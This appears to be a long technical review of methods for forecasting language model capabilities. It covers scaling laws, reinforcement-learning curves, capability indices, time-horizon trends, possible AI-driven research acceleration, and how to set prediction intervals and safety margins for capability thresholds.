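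The training data also matters. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mix fixed, and when they switched to web text alone, their models did no better than chance on code and maths. Developers often change their data between the small runs and the large one, which brings them closer to the situation in which Lourie, Hu and Cho saw trends reverse. Averages over dozens of tasks are steadier than results on single tasks because the irregularities partly cancel, but a capability threshold usually concerns one kind of ability.

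Nearly all the open evidence comes from small models. The largest run by Krajewski and colleagues at Apple used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and the largest Pythia model used about 2 × 10²². Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. A model of that size takes about 2,500 times the compute of the largest Apple run, but Apple's law has been shown to hold over only a 6.7-fold increase in compute.

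### Forecasting an ability before it appears

The methods so far need small models that show at least a trace of the ability. Snell and colleagues looked for a way to forecast an ability when every available model is still guessing. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, in other words in a weaker model, and that more fine-tuning examples move the starting point further. So they fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, recorded the loss at which scores began to rise in each case, and fitted

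E(D) = k · (log D)^a + c

where D is the number of examples and E is the loss at which the ability appears. Reducing D to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted this law to intermediate models from a 3-billion-parameter training run and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks the prediction fell within 0.1 of the true loss. They then held back more of the stronger intermediate models to test how far ahead, in compute, the method would have worked. It would have worked 4.3 times ahead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 3.9 times ahead on GSM8K, and only 2.3 and 1.9 times ahead on the other two tasks.

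A tolerance of 0.1 is generous. Using the refitted Chinchilla constants, it is about the difference in loss between a 3-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens each, and the larger model takes about four times as much compute to train. Many of the predictions were much closer than that, but a forecast that only just met the standard could be off by as much compute as it was meant to look ahead. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts look much less far ahead than OpenAI's, which spanned a thousandfold increase in compute.

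They also tried the method on APPS, a harder programming test on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the prediction.

For their hinted scaling laws, van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier instead of training the model for it. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and vary the amount of help. Even weak models score above zero with enough help. A single formula relates the score to compute and help, and setting the help to zero gives a forecast of the unaided score.

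They tested this on Delphi, the open model ladder whose loss was highly predictable. Its largest model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, scored 25.9 percent on GSM8K. A standard law fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. The hinted law came within 3 points when fitted to only the models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. Across all the model families and benchmarks they report, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

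This is the best published result for abilities that small models lack, though it is a backtest. The method's average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points with one training run at each size instead of several. The method also needs problems with reliable worked solutions, which will be harder to find as models take on problems few people can solve.

Other researchers look inside the model for early signs of an ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when a model will form induction heads, components that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The method never falsely predicted the ability in 18 runs where the researchers had deliberately prevented it from developing. Like NeuNeu, the method needs a training run already under way, and the ability that induction heads provide is very simple compared with those in safety policies.

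### Dangerous capabilities

None of these forecasts concerned a dangerous capability. The benchmarks mostly tested school science, maths, general knowledge and short programming tasks, and van Adrichem and colleagues leave safety evaluations for future work. In the closest attempt described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Jones and others forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. They extrapolated from a small number of test queries to the much larger number a model receives after release, so the model had to be trained already.

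Part of the obstacle is that the tests can be expensive and slow. A ladder needs many models and many attempts per model, and van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. Small models would fail almost every time, so most of that money would be spent on attempts that score zero. Trials that measure how much a model helps people do harm can take months to plan, run and analyse.

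*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a shortcut for such trials: use past results to estimate how gains on public benchmarks translate into gains in harmful ability, then apply that relation to new models. In principle, a developer could apply it to forecast benchmark scores before training, but this would add a third uncertain step to the two the developer already has. The proposal does not yet include a test of how well the formula predicts.

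## Do forecasts hold once reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are added?

Most of the forecasts so far concern a model at the end of pretraining or soon after. By the time users get the model, the developer has also trained it with reinforcement learning, connected it to tools such as a web browser or code interpreter, and let it write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. These additions make the model more capable without changing the pretraining loss.

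Reinforcement learning can make rare successes routine, so a model that solved a certain kind of maths problem once in fifty attempts may learn to solve most such problems. Tools do the work that the model does badly, such as long multiplication. Longer reasoning uses *inference compute*, the computation used when someone runs the model, and helps most on tasks with many steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90 percent of the time completes the whole task 12 percent of the time. If it also checks its work and corrects half its mistakes, it succeeds 36 percent of the time, with no change in the loss.

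### Equal loss, unequal ability

In December 2026, Kaplan compared pretraining loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table shows Kaplan's values, as 机器之心 lists them, next to the same models' scores on Epoch AI's public index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
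| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The three Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 have losses equal to three decimal places, yet the last scored 10.5 points higher on AECI than the first. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4o by 22 points with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A ranking by loss alone would have put GPT-4.5 first of the four OpenAI models, but it came third.

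Comparisons between the two companies are less reliable than comparisons within each one. The companies measure loss on different text, and Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but only the publicly available versions of OpenAI's. The comparisons within each company hold on the public index, where Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) and o3 (144 to 149) do not overlap.

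Anthropic's 2026 models show no consistent relationship between the size of a drop in loss and the gain in ability either. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with a loss 0.002 lower, while the unreleased November model scored 6.9 points more than Fable 5.2 with a loss 0.012 lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound. Developers want an upper bound when they decide how much security a model will need.

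Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how quickly ability grows when loss stays the same. Ivanov modeled the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, as a function of the pretrained model's loss (corrected for differences between tokenizers) and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open models improved overall.

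On these figures, a developer who forecast loss perfectly but converted it to ECI with a year-old formula would predict a score about 7 points too low. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, and the Sonnet models gained ability at constant loss about twice as fast.

Forecasts based on pretraining loss can also overestimate progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress came from post-training. A change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o makes that comparison less certain. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. ECI did not speed up nearly as much. Anyone who had attributed the earlier gains to the small fall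 in loss would have expected far too much from the later, larger fall.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning follows a regular curve of its own, a developer could forecast its contribution separately. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for such a curve in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. They found that scores rise along an S-curve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, gives the formula as

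r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here r is the score after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, r₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how quickly the score rises toward the ceiling.

Suppose a model starts at 30 percent, with a ceiling of 60 percent, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. It will score 36 percent after 500 hours, 40 percent after 1,000, 45 percent after 2,000 and 59 percent after 50,000. The ceiling is hard to determine from the early results. A curve with a ceiling of 70 percent, B = 0.88 and C_mid = 3,570 matches the first three scores to within about 0.2 points but gives 66 percent after 50,000 hours.

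Khatri and colleagues had enough data to avoid this problem in their main test. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and found that the second half followed it closely. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. When they trained on maths and code together, the scores in each subject still followed an S-curve.

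This is good evidence that reinforcement learning is predictable once it is under way, but it helps much less before training, because the starting score and the ceiling both depend on a pretrained model that does not exist yet. Doubling the length of a run is also a short extrapolation compared with the thousandfold ones that OpenAI and Meta attempted for pretraining. The predicted score is for validation problems that resemble the training problems, so it cannot be used to estimate how much practice at maths and code will improve a model's ability to break into a computer network.

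The experiments were also small by frontier standards. At the A100's full rated speed, 100,000 GPU-hours is about 10²³ FLOP. Even on chips ten times as fast, it would be about 1 percent of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Learning from models that already exist

Developers can also study finished models, including their competitors'. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted scaling laws to about 100 public models without training any themselves. This is difficult because model families differ in how much compute they need to reach the same level; one might need 10²³ FLOP and another 3 × 10²³.

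Ruan and colleagues reduced each model's scores on many standard benchmarks to a few numbers that capture most of the differences between models. They assumed that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into the underlying abilities these numbers represent. A single S-curve for all families then relates those abilities to the score on a harder task.

This method showed that several supposedly emergent abilities rose smoothly and were predictable from small models. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an *agent*, a model that works through a task by taking repeated actions, from its scores on simpler tests. For some uses of inference compute, it predicted how much models would gain. These were writing out their reasoning and *self-consistency*, which means producing several answers and choosing the most common one.

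These were backtests published in May 2024, a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. After that, models in the same family could differ greatly in efficiency. GPT-4o and o1, for example, have the same pretraining loss, but their scores are about 15 points apart. Treating reasoning models as a new family solves the problem, but only after developers have released enough of them to fit a new line. The agent prediction also starts from the new model's scores on simpler tests, so a developer using it before training would have to forecast those scores first.

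In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) backtested six forecasting methods and chose one to predict future scores on agent benchmarks. The method uses a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons judged by people, then uses that rating to predict its benchmark score. They applied it to SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair; Cybench, a cybersecurity test; and RE-Bench, which measures skill at AI research. For RE-Bench, they had scores from only eight frontier models.

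"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" (February 2025) predicted that the best agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-Bench Verified by the start of 2026, and that agents with simple supporting software would solve 54 percent. The paper included the caveat that both figures might be too low because its method left out recent progress in using inference compute. In November 2025 Anthropic reported about 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high. That is a respectable error over most of a year, and smaller than the errors in many compute-based forecasts of hard tasks.

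### Forecasting by date

A trend based on models' release dates includes the effects of everything developers do to improve them, so the forecaster does not need to know how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning. However, this method requires a measure that stays useful for years, and most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy in a year or two.

ECI is one solution. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the values that best explain all the known scores:

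expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

The constant a sets how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. On a benchmark with difficulty 150 and a = 0.15, a model with ability 140 should score 18 percent and one with ability 160 should score 82 percent. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of unofficial notes on an Anthropic system card, AECI adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public scores.

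The other common measure is METR's *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model's success rate is 50 percent. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length.

Both trends steepened in 2024. Epoch AI dates the change in ECI to April, when the best scores began to rise 90 percent faster, and the change in time horizons to October, when growth sped up by 40 percent. A rough calculation with ECI scores suggests how far forecasts would have fallen short. A straight line from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 reaches 137 by November 2025, the month Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its range,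 which makes the line much steeper, gives only 146.

Forecasts that expect a break from the trend can also be wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking there was a reasonable case that much larger reinforcement-learning runs would raise the time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. Progress did speed up, but by much less. Greenblatt estimates that the time horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

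In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 110 days. The best horizon in March 2025 had been about an hour. From there, the long-run trend of doubling every 210 days would have given about 7.5 hours by November 2026, and doubling every 135 days would have given about 23. The newer tasks are harder, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a forecast based on the long-run trend would have been far too low.

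Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which kind of curve would have forecast best. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early data, scored their predictions for later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. On ECI, time horizons and an index of maths tests, two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

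However, several accelerating curves did almost as well. They stay close together over six months, but some eventually rise far above a straight line, so the test gives little guidance for a forecast several years ahead. Also, nobody could have fitted the second line before reasoning models existed.

A fourth measure, built from a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these. The other three measures rely heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. So an index trend may overstate progress in areas such as practical biology, where checking an answer can require a laboratory.

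In early 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 AECI points above the trend line through the company's earlier models. That line rose 13.6 points a year, so the model arrived about five months ahead of trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above the same line. A trend in the best available score can predict roughly when some company will reach a given level, but it is much less precise about a particular developer's next model, which is what a safety plan has to cover.

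### Why the trends broke

The cause of a break in the trend determines which trend line to extend. After a one-off gain from a new training method, progress might continue at its new pace or slow down again. If the gain came from an unusually large increase in compute, companies may not be able to repeat it. If AI systems are speeding up the research that produces their successors, progress will soon exceed even the new trend line.

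Most explanations of the 2024 break start with reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

The more recent break is more controversial. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the assessment's main conclusion, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The unreleased models make it hard to maintain the milder reading that public models alone could support, in which Mythos Preview was a single step up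 and the pace otherwise stayed the same.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up only once, Anthropic's speedup may reflect large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning arriving there a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody credited AI research assistants with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

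The loss figures are evidence against this being the full explanation. Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 in the internal model of November 2026, and reinforcement learning cannot have caused that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025, well before the supposed late arrival. But reinforcement learning may still account for part of the change. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, without any increase in research effort.

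Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model might reflect an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. Later evidence has weakened this idea, as newer models have continued the rise and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, although Mythos Preview could be an exception. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to better algorithms.

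On who found those algorithms, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified in Mythos Preview to human research. This need not contradict METR's assessment, which came half a year later, when Anthropic's researchers were working with much stronger models.

Part of the acceleration may also come from the measures themselves. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the distance between two ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, as the distance between two IQ scores does, and that developers' choices influence which benchmarks exist. ECI and time horizons could therefore both show an acceleration because of a shared flaw, in which case neither would confirm the other. Such a flaw could exaggerate the 2024 break, but it is a less plausible explanation for 2026, when pretraining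 loss, a very different measure, also began to fall faster.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence about AI's own contribution. The published assessment omits the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both Anthropic and METR were unsure how to combine it.

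## How uncertain are the forecasts, and how large a margin does that imply?

Most of the forecasts so far were single numbers, such as a predicted loss or a predicted score on one benchmark. A developer deciding how much security a planned model needs also has to know how far off that number might be. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, point out that several earlier scaling studies gave predictions without measuring their uncertainty.

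### Two kinds of interval

A *confidence interval* for a fitted curve shows how precisely the data determine the curve. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain a new result with a stated probability, and it is always wider. Even if a developer knew the curve exactly, the next model would still score a little above or below it, because its random starting parameters, the order of its training text and the choice of test questions all affect the score. Training more small models shrinks the confidence interval towards zero but doesn't remove this variation in the next model's score.

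For a straight line fitted to n models, the standard error of a prediction for a new model is

s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here s is the residual error, the typical distance between the fitted models and the line. The new model's position on the horizontal axis is x₀, the average position of the fitted models is x̄, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. Leaving out the 1 gives the standard error for the confidence interval.

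A straight line would eventually predict scores above 100 percent, so forecasters often fit it to the *logit* of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)). Scores of 50, 73 and 88 percent have logits of about 0, 1 and 2.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains six models. The smallest uses 10²⁰ FLOP and each of the others uses √10 (about 3.2) times as much compute as the one before, so the largest uses about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP. Their scores rise from about 5 to 18 percent, or 0.6 logits for each tenfold increase in compute, with a residual error of 0.1 logits around the fitted line. Extending that line to 10²⁵ FLOP gives a forecast of 50 percent.

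On a log₁₀ scale, x₀ is 25, x̄ is 21.25 and Sxx is 4.375. The standard error is 0.1 × √(1 + 0.167 + 3.214), or 0.209 logits. For a 95 percent interval, the developer multiplies this by 2.776 rather than the usual 1.96, because six points give only a rough estimate of s. This gives a margin of 0.58 logits either way, or a score between about 36 and 64 percent.

Almost three quarters of the variance comes from the slope term, so the confidence interval at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 37 to 63 percent, is nearly as wide as the prediction interval. With ten models at each of the six sizes, the confidence interval would shrink to 47 to 53 percent, but the prediction interval would shrink only to 44 to 56 percent. A developer who then mistook the confidence interval for the prediction interval would be badly overconfident.

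### From an upper bound to a margin

Safety planning should use a one-sided upper bound, because a model that turns out stronger than forecast may lack the safeguards it needs. In the example, the one-sided 95 percent bound is 2.132 standard errors above the forecast, at about 61 percent. Even if all the assumptions hold, one model in twenty will exceed it.

The *margin* is the distance kept between a forecast and a threshold to allow for error. The bound is 0.446 logits above the forecast. Scores rise by 0.6 logits per tenfold increase in compute, so this gap equals the gain from about 5.5 times more compute (0.74 powers of ten). To allow for this error, the developer should prepare for the score that the line gives at 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the run will use only 10²⁵.

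The rule is to act when the upper bound, not the central forecast, reaches the capability threshold. Suppose a policy requires stronger security at a score of 60 percent. The central line reaches 60 percent at about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer who relied on it would start the 10²⁵ run with its existing security. The upper bound reaches 60 percent at about 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so under the rule the developer would strengthen its security before starting. (Some company policies use a fixed buffer instead of calculating one for each forecast.)

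The margin grows with the distance of the extrapolation. For the same six models:

| Planned compute | Forecast score | One-sided 95 percent upper bound | Margin in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 23% | 29% | 3.1 times |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 35% | 44% | 4.0 times |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50% | 61% | 5.5 times |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 65% | 76% | 7.8 times |

Noise has a stronger effect on the margin. Doubling the residual error from 0.1 to 0.2 logits would raise the margin at 10²⁵ FLOP to a factor of about 31, and halving it to 0.05 would lower the margin to 2.4. The margin would also be 31 if the error stayed at 0.1 but scores rose half as fast, because the same error in the score would then correspond to far more compute. A test with few questions, or an ability that improves slowly, can make a forecast nearly useless for setting a compute limit.

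One well-placed extra run reduces the margin considerably. If the developer trains a seventh model with 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3 percent of the planned compute, and the noise and slope stay the same, the margin at 10²⁵ FLOP falls from 5.5 times to 3.4 times.

### Errors that the formula leaves out

The formula accounts for noise between runs, the small number of models used to fit the curve, and the distance of the extrapolation. It assumes that the curve has the right shape and that the planned model is trained with the same recipe as the small ones.

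Even the noise between identical runs is hard to estimate, because developers rarely train the same model twice. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) refitted scaling laws to several published collections of training runs. In one collection, 214 of the 232 combinations of model size and data had only one run. In the other 18, the losses of repeated runs typically differed by 0.027, but in three cases they differed by 0.17 to 0.36, about as large as the scaling laws' errors on held-out runs. A developer with one run at each size could not tell whether any of its losses was unusually high by chance.

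*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows a 90 percent band that widens as the forecast moves away from a set of synthetic runs. The calculation fixes the floor of the loss in advance and assumes a power law, so the band leaves out some of the uncertainty. Estimating the floor as well would add uncertainty, and a change in the training data or the optimization method could alter the curve itself.

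The choice of formula can affect a forecast's accuracy more than the noise around the fitted curve. *Skaling* compares formulas on 112 high-compute runs after fitting each formula to the same lower-compute runs. The revised formula's loss predictions were off by 0.60 percent on average, and the plain Hoffmann formula's were off by 3.9 times as much. The Hoffmann formula's error was largest, at 3.5 percent, for models with a near-optimal ratio of data to parameters, where a developer might expect it to be most reliable.

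The data used to fit a forecast often cannot show which curve is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to METR's time horizons. All four match the past about equally well, but they disagree strongly about the future. An interval calculated from only one curve does not account for the uncertainty about which curve is right.

Mlodozeniec and Frei found ambiguous fits, which show that this can happen even within one formula. They propose calculating the range of predictions from every set of constants that fits almost as well as the best one. Their algorithm divides the possible constants into boxes, works out the smallest fitting error that any point in each box could have, and discards the boxes that cannot contain a good fit. The resulting range is guaranteed to include the predictions of every fit within a chosen tolerance, such as 1 percent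 of the best.

This range has no probability attached and assumes that the formula is right, but it is a useful check on the margin. On the four published ladders, the extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in compute when extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, almost the same distance as in the example. If the central forecast lay midway between the extremes on a logarithmic scale, the more optimistic curve would imply an advantage equal to about 4 to 12 times the compute. The formula's margin of 5.5 times falls within that range, but it covers only random error around a known type of curve. A cautious developer would calculate the upper bound under several plausible curves and use the highest.

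Changes in method are harder to allow for. The five- to twentyfold gain from post-training that Heim and Koessler cited would use up most or all of the margin in the example, even if the forecast of the pretrained model were perfect. A developer can adjust the forecast for an improvement it has already measured, but not for a technique that someone invents during the run. For example, if the developer has measured that a new recipe has the same effect as tripling the compute, it should read the line at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where the forecast is 57 percent and the upper bound 68 percent.

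The score used to check a forecast is also uncertain. *how to game the metr plot* quotes a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Forecasts of 2 hours and 20 hours would both have been consistent with that measurement. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the estimates have become more sensitive to analysis choices as models approach the limit of the test's tasks. When METR corrected one modelling mistake, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of earlier models changed less, so such an error can distort the trend as well as individual estimates.

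### How well published intervals have held

*Bootstrapping*, the resampling method behind Hoffmann and colleagues' overly narrow interval, is the most common way to put an interval on a scaling law. The forecaster refits the curve to hundreds of random samples of the runs, each of which can include the same run more than once, and uses the spread of the predictions as the interval. Bryant and Liu use 200 resamples for their own results but warn against treating the spread as a prediction interval. The spread measures how much the fit varies, but it leaves out how far a new model's result may scatter around the curve and doesn't show whether the formula is consistently wrong. More runs narrow the interval even if the formula is wrong.

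The uncertainty that an interval captures also depends on what the forecaster resamples. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) gives 95 percent intervals for prediction error based on 10,000 resamples of the test runs alone. The fitted laws stay fixed, so, as the paper acknowledges, the intervals include neither the randomness of training nor the uncertainty of the fit. One dataset had 15 test runs, and resampling them 10,000 times does not make the test larger.

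Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible curves and give more weight to those that match the data. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on 1.6 million synthetic curves. Some fell smoothly, some fell in stages, and some fell, rose and fell again. Given the first part of a real curve, the network produces a probability distribution for the rest. This helps when the early part is ambiguous, such as a flat stretch that could mean a model has stopped improving or has not yet started.

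They compared the stated probability of each prediction interval with how often results fell within it. Their method was better calibrated than the alternatives on three of four groups of datasets. But its mean squared errors of 0.05 to 0.11 correspond to a typical gap of 23 to 34 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so its intervals would be a poor basis for a 95 percent safety bound.

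The method's synthetic examples also deliberately left out any later break if a curve was still falling at the end of the observed part. Lee and colleagues reasoned that almost anything could happen after such a point, and that allowing for it would make the uncertainty excessive and the predictions poor. That choice is sensible for planning a compute budget, but a forecaster who used the method before 2024 would have excluded the kind of break that reasoning models brought.

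*Quantile* methods estimate chosen points of the distribution directly, such as the score that 90 percent of results will fall below. Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu to do this, and its intervals from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained 77.6 percent of the results, compared with an expected 80 percent. That is the clearest published coverage rate for forecasts of downstream scores. But NeuNeu makes its forecasts after a fifth of each run is complete, so this result is of little help in deciding how wide an interval should be before training starts.

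Cai and colleagues tested their prediction intervals on models they had left out of the fit. They used scores from 285 open models on 12 benchmarks and assumed that models in the same family share hidden strengths in areas such as maths and following instructions. They predicted the scores of larger models, including Qwen 2 72B and Llama 3 70B, from smaller models in the same families. Nearly all the 95 percent intervals contained the actual score.

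This is closer to a developer's problem, but the full dataset included models of up to about 180 billion parameters. The test was to predict a larger model in a known family, within the range of sizes that other families had already reached. The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks and wide for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about short stories), where scores did not rise consistently with size. Most of the width came from real variation between models, so adding more models to the fit would do little to narrow the intervals.

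### Estimating the upper boundary directly

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, published in February 2026, estimates the score that few models with a given amount of pretraining compute will exceed, which is the quantity a safety rule needs most. Hanlin Zhang and three colleagues collected the scores of thousands of open models after post-training and fitted the usual S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute, instead of the average. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until about 2 percent of the models lie above it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated boundary was 42 percent on GPQA, 54 percent on MATH Level 5 (hard maths problems) and 83 percent on IFEval (following instructions).

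The models came from many developers with different post-training methods, so the boundary includes some of the variation that a single company's ladder misses. To test how long the boundary holds, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. This is a good result, but it still allows up to 4 percent of models to exceed the boundary, twice as many as intended.

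On MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, too many newer models exceeded the boundary. In a separate fit by model size, the maths boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the boundary for models of that size rose from 15 to 52 percent. A developer relying on the early maths boundary would have badly underestimated what a model of the same size could do a few years later.

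Zhang and colleagues avoided extrapolating by testing only the amounts of compute that both periods had in common. Their coverage rates therefore show how well the boundary holds up over time, but not whether it holds for a model larger than any before it. They acknowledge that a new kind of recipe could also raise the boundary. The method would detect this only when the next generation of models exceeded the old boundary. A flat boundary that ignored compute was off by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve, so a boundary can have nearly the right coverage even if it is little help in predicting what extra compute will do.

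### Conformal prediction and its assumption

*Conformal prediction* builds an interval from a forecasting method's past errors. If 95 percent of earlier forecasts were no more than 8 points too low, the forecaster adds about 8 points to the next forecast to get the upper end of the interval. This works even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the forecasting formula is wrong, but the new error must be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that it is no more likely than any of them to be the largest.

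This assumption is hard to justify for a model larger than all its predecessors. Bryant and Liu try to make the past errors resemble the one they want to predict. They sort the runs by compute, fit the law to the 40 percent that used the least, and record its errors on the rest. They repeat this, raising the cutoff 5 percentage points at a time until it passes 85 percent, and use the collected errors to form a 90 percent interval. Every recorded error is therefore an extrapolation error. But the same high-compute runs appear in several rounds, so the errors give less information than the same number of independent errors would, and none of them comes from beyond the largest run in the collection.

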